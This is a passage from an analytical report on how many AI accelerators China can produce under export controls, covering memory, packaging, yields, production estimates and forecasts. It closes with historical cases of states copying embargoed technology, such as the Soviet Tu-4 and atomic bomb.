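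TrendForce blames the delays to CXMT's HBM3 partly on technical barriers and partly on localisation mandates (official pressure to use domestic suppliers). That pressure would have caused little delay if Chinese tools were already as good as foreign ones.

### Huawei's own memory

Huawei sells its current accelerator, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same logic dies but different Huawei-branded memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones, rather than HBM, because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM.

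The 950DT needs HBM, and Huawei has not said who makes it. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, supply most of it. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) recounts claims published by the storage news site *Block & Files* that Huawei also runs DRAM plants through a joint venture with the memory maker SwaySure. Huawei denies this.

Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT at the same speed. Epoch AI thinks this version most likely uses four stacks of eight dies instead of twelve, since CXMT is better able to make the shorter stacks. Using fewer dies per stack is another way to limit compounding yield losses, but it reduces the memory by a third.

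In February 2027, Huawei will present a more ambitious design, a custom HBM, at a chip conference in San Francisco. It has 4,096 data connections per stack, twice as many as HBM4 (also reported in TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026). With that many connections, a stack could match HBM3E's 1.2 terabytes a second while running each connection at a quarter of the speed, which is a sensible choice for a company whose suppliers struggle with speed.

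According to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026), the design bonds five layers as whole wafers. This avoids handling thin dies one by one, but the factory can no longer choose which dies to stack together, so the layers' yields multiply. If 85 per cent of the dies on each wafer work, 44 per cent of the stacks have five good layers. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM dies work, and at that yield only about one stack in 190 would have five good layers. Spare cells would improve both figures, but the design needs a DRAM factory with much better yields than CXMT's HBM line seems to have. The design was presented in a conference paper, which doesn't show that anyone can make it in volume.

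### Whether packaging can make up for older logic

Analysts often consider packaging the step in the chain that China can replace most easily. Foreign companies have sent assembly work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Tongfu already works with CXMT on HBM. The flash-memory maker YMTC uses hybrid bonding in its ordinary products, and Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* predicts that YMTC will apply that experience to HBM assembly.

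Packaging can also compensate for a weak logic factory by letting it make smaller dies. In the first yield example, only 1.7 per cent of H200-sized dies work, but 13 per cent would work at half that size. If the factory tests the small dies and joins the good ones in pairs, it gets more than seven times as much working silicon from each wafer. Huawei appears to have done something like this. Its previous accelerator, the 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many reportedly from TSMC. The 950 depends more on SMIC, and its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each.

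The same reasoning explains most of Huawei's plans for the next two years. Huawei expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to perform four times as well as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only 20 per cent more transistors into the same area by then, so most of the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come from putting more silicon in each package.

After that, Huawei wants to stack one layer of logic circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest accelerators fits 224 million. Two stacked SMIC layers would therefore hold about as many transistors as one TSMC layer in the same footprint, but they would need twice the wafer area and there would be more heat to remove.

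Huawei has started with phones, and reports that partial folding made its 2026 phone chip 54 per cent denser. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are small and run cool. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of phone-sized dies work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies do at the same defect rate. When the factory bonds whole wafers, both layers have to work, which cuts the yield to 49 per cent for the phone chip and less than 2 per cent for the large one. No Ascend chip will use the method until 2030, and Nvidia plans to stack much denser dies in 2028. Packaging can therefore help a state reach volume production with older logic, but parity is unlikely while the leaders use the same techniques on better dies.

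Chinese firms are good at packaging partly because they can still buy Austrian, Dutch and Japanese machines, so their success does not show how well a state could do without foreign suppliers. Replacing those machines looks much easier than replacing a lithography scanner, since several firms in several countries make most of them, but Chinese toolmakers have not yet had to supply a whole stacking line.

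### Why memory became the tighter limit

Chinese accelerator makers can't get as much HBM as they would use. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified it as Huawei's bottleneck in September 2025. Huawei has since designed one version of its main product around ordinary memory. According to a report by The Information, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has also told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory because Chinese memory makers can't supply enough. It asked some of those customers to find the memory themselves, despite American controls on selling it to China.

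Prices also support this account, but they are weaker evidence. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their accelerators by 20 to 50 per cent in 2026 as memory costs rose, according to Reuters. Memory is scarce everywhere, though, and even Nvidia is considering using less of it in its next flagship. Logic also remains a problem for Huawei, which would otherwise have had little reason to shrink its dies.

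An accelerator also needs a lot of memory silicon. The H200's six stacks contain 48 DRAM dies of a little over one square centimetre each, and their combined area is more than six times that of its logic die. If only a quarter of the memory dies end up in a working stack, nearly 200 must be made for each accelerator.

Some of the shortage comes from CXMT's commercial choices. Wang and colleagues expect it to assign only about 30,000 of its 350,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. An ordinary DRAM wafer holds more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, at a better margin, and the prospectus for CXMT's share listing does not mention HBM. The government could order a faster switch, and Wang and colleagues assume that it will press the company and that HBM will rise to 100,000 wafers a month in 2028. That would be 12 per cent of the world's HBM wafers, but less than 5 per cent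 of working stacks if yields stayed at 25 per cent in China and 70 per cent elsewhere. A sudden switch would also require many more machines to etch and fill vertical holes, the stacking tools that export controls cover best.

Epoch AI expects the memory limit to loosen within about two years. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so weak logic would again become the larger handicap. The forecast depends on CXMT's yields improving and its new plants opening on time, but it seems more likely than a decades-long memory shortage.

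A fully isolated state would wait longer. CXMT makes its DRAM without EUV, and its next process can probably avoid it too, as Micron's did. CXMT still needs immersion scanners, though, and a state with only a few domestic ones would have to divide them between logic and memory.

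## How many AI chips China makes under export controls

Progress in lithography, materials, memory and packaging eventually shows in how many accelerators a country makes and how well they perform. Huawei, China's largest supplier, will probably make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025. That is a quarter of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, but Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

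### Competing counts

Huawei does not publish production figures, so analysts estimate them from the parts it can get. Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on memory supplies. It counts 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with ordinary memory, 430,000 older 910Cs with foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mostly from stockpiles, 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and another 80,000 with foreign HBM. The total of 1.5 million matches the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

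Patel and colleagues counted both dies and memory stacks in September 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, McGuire instead took the high end of published projections, then doubled those figures for a deliberately generous scenario.

| Estimate | Basis | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | Official statement | 200,000 (all Chinese makers) | – |
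| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Dies and memory stacks | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | High end of published projections | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| McGuire, generous case | Double the median | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Memory supply | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up units and years. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* gave a target of up to 1.6 million dies, including enough for 600,000 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so reading "dies" as "chips" can overstate output by up to a factor of two. McGuire credits Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 for 2025, and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 assuming Huawei would have only Chinese HBM. McGuire's generous scenario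 for 2025, about 800,000 chips, is therefore the central estimate of two other groups. His main conclusion still holds, because even that many chips come to only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power that year.

The Commerce Department's figure may leave out chips with dies made abroad, or it may be too low, as Patel and colleagues think. The department also runs the export controls, and a low number makes them look effective. Estimates for 2024 differ just as widely. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites an estimate of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while Patel and colleagues estimate 507,000 Ascends of all types.

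Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's unit counts. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Dividing revenue by the unit counts gives about $9,400 a chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026, which looks low beside the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. The cheaper 950PR would lower the average, and chips that Huawei keeps for its own data centres may not count as sales. But Epoch AI's 2026 count of 1.5 million chips could also be somewhat too high.

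Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts Chinese firms' total deliveries in 2025 at 1.65 million chips, about twice Huawei's output. But Epoch AI attributes about 80 per cent of the computing power Chinese makers produce to Huawei, so the other firms' chips must be much weaker on average.

### Share of the world's new computing power

Epoch AI compares chips in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and has the same peak speed as the H200. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. On this measure, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the figure is at most 6 per cent.

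Estimating Chinese makers' share of the world total requires another assumption. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's installed AI computing capacity at up to two thirds. If Nvidia also supplies two thirds of this year's new capacity, the world is adding about 35 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese makers together would provide roughly 3 per cent of that.

The quality gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is growing. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI and McGuire expect the best Nvidia chip to be about 17 times faster than the best Ascend in 2027. The 950 has a lower rated speed than the 910C it replaces. McGuire sees this as a sign that Chinese factories struggle to make large dies, which is consistent with Huawei's decision to shrink them.

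### SMIC's wafers and yields

SMIC makes the dies for the 910 series on an improved version of its 7-nanometre process, and those for the 950 on a denser successor called N+3. It does not publish yields for either process. Patel and colleagues describe its 7-nanometre yields as poor and assume they are lower than those of TSMC, Intel or Samsung.

Even a very low yield would not stop Huawei from making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. Those chips need 2.14 million dies, or about 2.7 million if packaging ruins a fifth of them. About 140 of these dies fit on a wafer.

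| Share of dies that work | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,100 |
| 30% | 5,200 |
| 10% | 15,600 |

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC can process 45,000 to 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At a 10 per cent yield, Huawei would need between a quarter and a third of that capacity. But phone chips and other designers' chips are made from the same wafers. Cambricon alone aims to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

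Slow production may hurt SMIC more than its yields do. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. An engineer who changes an early step and waits for the finished chip can therefore learn from only one or two rounds a year instead of four, so yields improve more slowly.

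### What still comes from abroad

These figures do not show what China could make alone. SMIC and CXMT print their chips on ASML scanners, and many of the Ascends sold so far also contain foreign dies, foreign memory or both.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC before that route closed. That was enough for all the chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025, which on their figures needed at most about 2.2 million dies, or 2.8 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. SMIC also made some of the dies, but its share is unknown, so Huawei's output of 800,000 chips in 2025 is very weak evidence of how many SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026.

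Huawei also relied on stockpiled memory. Chinese firms had acquired about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of them just before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. The size of China's output in 2026 therefore depends on whether chips made with stockpiled foreign memory are counted as Chinese.

| Memory included | Ascends, 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
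|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Chinese HBM and ordinary memory | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| All of these and foreign HBM | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.8% |

The second row applies if CXMT supplies the ordinary memory, which Epoch AI considers possible but has not confirmed. In that case, over 40 per cent of Huawei's computing output this year relies on foreign memory.

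Patel and colleagues' forecast that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 looks wrong, but their estimate for Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's later one. They underestimated Huawei's willingness to sell an accelerator without HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei aimed the 950PR at the part of running a model that needs the least memory speed.

Foreign factories also indirectly help China make AI chips. Xiaomi and Oppo can still have phone chips made at TSMC, so SMIC can use more of its wafers for AI chips. A state cut off from foreign suppliers would have to make both kinds of chip itself.

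### Foreign chips, bought and rented

Chinese AI developers have kept using foreign accelerators under the export controls. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, mostly models slowed to meet the export rules. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that in 2025 China hosted 14 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, against about three quarters in the United States, but that its chip production was only 1 to 4 per cent of the American level. Most of the computing power in Chinese data centres must therefore have come from foreign chips.

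Access to foreign chips can quickly narrow China's gap in computing power with the United States. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of its Blackwell chip. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

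Until November 2026, American rules also let Chinese firms rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, although they could not import them. The remote-access rule of that month now requires licences for large rentals. BIS (2026) says it wants to bring remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It places tighter limits on foreign factories accepting advanced designs from firms that BIS has not approved, which should make it less likely that Chinese firms obtain another stock of TSMC dies.

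Losing rented chips would hurt Chinese labs, which are already short of computing power. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called this shortage its biggest constraint. Goujon and colleagues warned in August 2026 that renting from foreign cloud providers was only a partial solution and that new American rules could take it away. Because the November rule allows for licences, some renting may continue.

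### Making do with weaker chips

Developers can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 accelerators so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 this way, and its next system will link 8,192. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

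In the 8,192-chip system, however, distant chips share links, so the software has to place tasks that communicate heavily on nearby chips. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

The number of Ascend chips needed to replace one Nvidia chip depends on the task. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, compared the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300. One GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs for inference, or running a finished model, and eight to ten for training a large model. Training requires more raw arithmetic, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so one slow or failed machine can hold up thousands of others.

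Electricity is a smaller obstacle. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy as a GB300 for each word fragment it generates, while the older 910C uses about three times as much. In CloudMatrix systems, 16,000 Ascends would draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, all 1.5 million Ascends made this year would draw about 2.2 gigawatts, the output of two typical nuclear power plants. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has more than enough for every chip it can plausibly make.

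More efficient models help too. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a model in mid-2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* describes a design that uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, or word fragment. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run as

C = 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters in use and T the number of tokens. Meituan trained on 35 trillion tokens, which gives about 10²⁵ operations. If every parameter had been in use for every token, the run would have taken 33 times as many.

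Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Cunningham finds the account plausible and estimates that the final run took about a month. This is the best evidence that Chinese hardware can support a large training run, and a clear advance on DeepSeek's failed attempt. But the model was not at the frontier. It scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing software, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 per cent.

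Meituan's 50,000 "domestic" chips are not evidence of isolated replication either, because some may contain Taiwanese silicon. Meituan has not named the chip, but it disclosed that memory was tight, and Cunningham infers that the chip is something like the Ascend 910B. The dies that Huawei got from TSMC fit the 910B.

Cunningham also estimates the computing power needed to train a stronger model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which probably took a little over twice as much computation as LongCat-2.0. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete such a run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish in five. The final run may use a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model, so Cunningham estimates that the whole programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs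 in 2026, enough for three to six such programmes if nobody used them for anything else. A state with about 3 per cent of the world's new computing power can therefore still train large models, but it can train far fewer of them.

### Whether controls speed up replacement

Many people in the chip industry argue that export controls are self-defeating because they force China to build what it used to buy. A ban on finished accelerators such as Nvidia's helps Huawei by sending it customers, revenue and engineers who learn its software. A ban on inputs such as lithography machines or HBM helps Chinese makers of those inputs in the same way, but it also deprives Huawei of products it needs now.

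Huawei's spending is the strongest firm-level evidence that export controls increase Chinese efforts to make chips domestically. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and $7.3 billion worth in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. It has also backed its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which has raised $2.8 billion. Huawei would have had little reason to do this if it could still order from TSMC. The rise in Chinese factories' purchases of domestic tools since October 2022 is further evidence, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the rollout of Chinese chips "seemingly accelerated" as controls tightened.

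Patel and colleagues calculated that if Huawei had enough HBM to use all of SMIC's advanced capacity, it could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026. That is an upper limit, since SMIC would have had to stop making almost everything else, but it is over three times Epoch AI's estimate of this year's production. Extra demand cannot add many chips while memory is the limit, so in the short run a ban on Nvidia's chips mostly raises Huawei's prices and gives it more money to spend later.

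CXMT's history is also evidence against the idea that companies learn best in isolation. It caught up in ordinary memory while Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sold it machines and taught its engineers parts of the process. It has been slower to catch up in HBM, where controls are tighter, although HBM is also harder to make.

The timing makes the cause hard to identify. The first broad controls came in October 2022, and ChatGPT appeared the next month, so Chinese demand for accelerators would have risen sharply anyway. Chip subsidies also predate the controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put Chinese state support at more than $150 billion since 2014, five years before the United States blocked the sale of an EUV machine. Beijing's own delays in approving H200 imports, which Forkast reported had stalled sales to ten large Chinese firms, also push customers towards domestic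 chips.

A convincing test would compare restricted products or firms with similar unrestricted ones, as Makioka and Zhang did for Japan's chemical exports. Comparing Chinese chip patent counts before and after 2022 would not be enough, because the AI boom would also have raised them. On the evidence so far, controls have probably brought forward the date when China can do without foreign suppliers, but reduced the number of chips it makes until then. Goujon and colleagues similarly conclude that controls still hold China's total AI computing power well below the American level.

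### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Most published forecasts expect Chinese production to grow quickly and still fall behind, because Nvidia's output is growing too.

| Forecast | Year | Chinese output | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 2 million Ascends, about 1% of Nvidia's computing power | Huawei doubles its output in a year |
| McGuire, generous case | 2027 | 4 million Ascends, about 2% | The same growth from a higher base |
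| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | About 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1% | CXMT puts 100,000 wafers a month into HBM and Huawei gets 65% of the output |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | 2030 | 12–18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output | China processes 2 million memory wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM |

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 probably understates Huawei's total output, because it leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which make up half of this year's Ascends. Epoch AI sees no sign of such chips in Huawei's published plans, but in September Huawei announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, and the name suggests a successor to the 950PR. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would add nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents, raising Huawei's output from about 1 per cent of Nvidia's to 1.4 per cent.

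The optimistic case for 2030 requires Huawei's computing output to double every year from 2026. Memory makers would have to build the factories, and yields would have to improve at the same time. Nvidia will almost certainly produce more in 2030 than in 2028, so Huawei's actual share would be lower than 12 to 18 per cent.

The broker Bernstein expects China's supply of AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Wccftech's *China AI chip output is expected to far exceed domestic demand*. China could still have a tiny share of world computing power if its companies buy much less of it than American companies do. McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. However, he attributes the gap mainly to the shortage of chips,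 so Chinese demand would probably rise as more became available.

All of these forecasts assume that SMIC and CXMT keep running the Dutch, Japanese and American machines they already own, so none describes an isolated state. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese advanced lithography machines to matter until after 2030. If the MATCH Act or a similar rule stopped ASML from servicing its scanners in China, output in 2028 would depend on how long Chinese engineers could keep the scanners working without ASML's parts.

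## Earlier attempts to copy complex technology under embargo

China is still trying to replace foreign chip technology, so any completion date is a forecast. Earlier efforts can be checked against the historical record. In each of the four cases below, a state tried to copy complex technology that its rivals refused to sell, and it had more foreign help than the word "embargo" suggests.

| Attempt | Start | Working prototype | Volume production | Parity |
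|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber | June 1945 | May 1947 | 1948–49 | No |
| Soviet atomic bomb | August 1945 (full effort) | August 1949 | Early 1950s | Not needed to deter an attack |
| East German one-megabit memory chip | Mid-1980s | September 1988 | Never | No |
| Chinese WS-15 fighter engine | Around 2000 | In flight by 2022 | Apparently starting in 2026 | Unproven |

### The B-29 bomber

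In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union, which had unsuccessfully asked Washington for heavy bombers, kept them. On 22 June 1945 it began a programme to make exact copies, led by the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Tupolev's staff took one aircraft apart, kept another for reference and flew the third. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings of about 105,000 parts, and more than 900 factories, institutes and other bodies took part.

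The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after the programme began. More than 270 were in service by 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), and the fleet eventually reached 845.

Stalin had demanded an exact copy of the B-29, but Tupolev departed from the original wherever Soviet industry could not reproduce it. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to the American thickness of a sixteenth of an inch (1.59 millimetres), so the engineers used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The aircraft was still only 1 per cent heavier than a B-29. Its Soviet engine descended from American Wright designs that Soviet factories had earlier made under licence. No Soviet factory could make the huge tyres, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

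The Soviet Union reached volume production of the Tu-4 in three or four years, with complete aircraft to copy and a few foreign parts, but it did not reach parity. Engines overheated and propellers failed on early aircraft, and a Tu-4 could bomb New York only on a one-way mission. Jet fighters soon made bombers of this type obsolete.

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of Boeing's B-29 bomber, had about as many parts as an EUV machine. The EUV machine is harder to copy much more because of its tolerances than because of its number of parts. The Tu-4 could fly with some panels half as thick as Boeing's, but a bump a few atoms high makes an EUV mirror useless.

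### The atomic bomb

Soviet physicists worked on a bomb during the war, but Stalin gave them unlimited resources only after Hiroshima. They first tested one four years later, on 29 August 1949, whereas the American project had taken three and a half years. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), a summary of a history by David Holloway. Many of the labourers were prisoners.

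Espionage helped the Soviet atomic bomb project a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed on the method of detonation and a sketch of the bomb with its dimensions. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the first Soviet device copied the American plutonium design exactly, on the orders of the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria. The best estimates in Carnegie Quarterly are that Soviet scientists would have built a bomb without the stolen information by 1951 or 1952, so spying saved them two or three years.

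The Soviet Union had stolen bomb designs but still needed uranium. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a country with no uranium industry, where 565 people worked at the mines in April 1945 and donkeys carried the ore out of the mountains. The first research reactor needed about 50 tons of very pure uranium metal, which Soviet factories made from about 100 tons of uranium compounds that a search team had found in defeated Germany. By the end of 1948, about 300 German specialists and skilled workers were also in the Soviet Union.

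Uranium was a chokepoint by any measure in use today. A trust run by General Leslie Groves, who had led the American atomic bomb project, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, as Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* That gives an HHI above 9,400, close to gallium's. The shortage slowed the Soviet project significantly. But supply was concentrated because hardly anyone had wanted the metal before, and uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments looked for it.

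Unlike most forecasters, Groves knew about the uranium monopoly, and his forecasts were among the worst. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA still thought the probable date was mid-1953. Gordin finds that Groves was right about the obstacles, including the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy, but had not allowed for what Stalin could extract from a poor country by force.

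Forecasters also rarely specified what they were predicting. "Five years" could refer to the physics, a reactor, a test or a stockpile. Many people repeated the same number in 1945, 1947 and 1948 without noticing that the end date had moved. Forecasts for Chinese EUV machines disagree partly because they also leave the milestone undefined.

### Microchips in the Soviet bloc

From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to coordinate an embargo on the Soviet bloc that covered advanced electronics. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built Zelenograd, a city for microelectronics outside Moscow, and its managers increasingly chose to copy American products instead of designing their own. At the end of the decade the bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s.

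Copying led to volume production of some chips. East Germany's U880 processor, a copy of the American Zilog Z80 of 1976, entered production around 1980 and went into the country's home computers. But the copies arrived years after the originals, when American and Japanese firms were already selling better chips.

East Germany tried to close that gap with a one-megabit memory chip. In September 1988 the head of the Carl Zeiss works in Jena presented a sample to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Toshiba had by then been making one-megabit chips in volume for about two years. East Germany never made them in volume before the state collapsed.

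The Jena works gave East Germany an unusual advantage for a country of 16 million people. It was the eastern half of the optical firm whose western half now makes ASML's mirrors, and it built its own lithography equipment. Even so, the chip programme relied on Western and Japanese machines that the secret police and a state trading organisation obtained in breach of the embargo. The prototype therefore does not show what the country could have made with its own tools.

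In October 1989 East Germany's head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, told the Politburo that the country's microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed over 3 billion marks a year in subsidies. It is hard to say how much of the industry's failure came from the embargo. Planned economies also had trouble with quality in many goods that were not embargoed, and they had few of the private customers who pushed American and Japanese chipmakers to cut costs. China has those customers, so the Soviet bloc's record is a pessimistic guide to its prospects.

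### Chinese jet engines up to 2018

The turbine blades of a modern fighter engine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, with fine internal channels for cooling air. Few firms can make such engines, and the skill is mostly tacit.

China struggled to build jet engines even with help from foreign suppliers. It had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s and later bought Russian engines in quantity. Its WS-10 engine drew partly on documents for the Russian AL-31, according to 19FortyFive. Engines for its copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours at one point, compared with 400 for the original.

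China planned a much more powerful engine, the WS-15, for the J-20, a stealth fighter that entered service in 2017. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. In 2015 a WS-15 exploded in a ground test, and three years later an unnamed source said engineers had still not found the main cause of the engine's problems. At an air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines.

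### The argument that imitation has become harder

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) used China's J-20 fighter to challenge the common belief that rising powers catch up cheaply by copying. They argue that copying saves time and money only under two conditions. The imitator must have, or be able to acquire quickly, the laboratories, factories and skilled people needed to use a foreign design, which they call absorptive capacity. The knowledge behind the design must also spread easily.

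They think rising complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines in a 1958 fighter to 5.6 million in the F-35. Each new component can conflict with the others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

Civilian industry has also become less able to supply the skills and equipment a state needs to copy military technology. Car makers could switch to building aircraft during the First World War, but no car factory works to the standard of a modern stealth aircraft, which becomes visible on radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. The knowledge is also now spread across whole organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so one defector can take away only a fragment of what they know.

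Even the original maker of a technology can lose the knowledge needed to reproduce it. When the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process and had lost nearly all the staff who knew it. The effort took ten years to succeed and cost more than $90 million.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to catch up. In one, Germany tried to match HMS Dreadnought, which Britain commissioned in 1906 and which made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, had held back work on turbines and long-range gunnery, but it matched the British ships in three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 per cent of German shells and 2.45 per cent of British shells hit their targets.

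China had far more help than Germany in copying foreign technology. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters, and it obtained the wreck of an American F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Yet after some twenty years its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22, with weaker engines and a shape that radar could detect more easily. China did no better than Germany despite this help, which suggests that stolen data and open trade do not make imitation easy.

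They also estimate that copying made the J-20 only 14 to 20 per cent cheaper than the F-22. The prices they cite, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, which is still modest for an aircraft that did not match the original.

### Objections to the comparison

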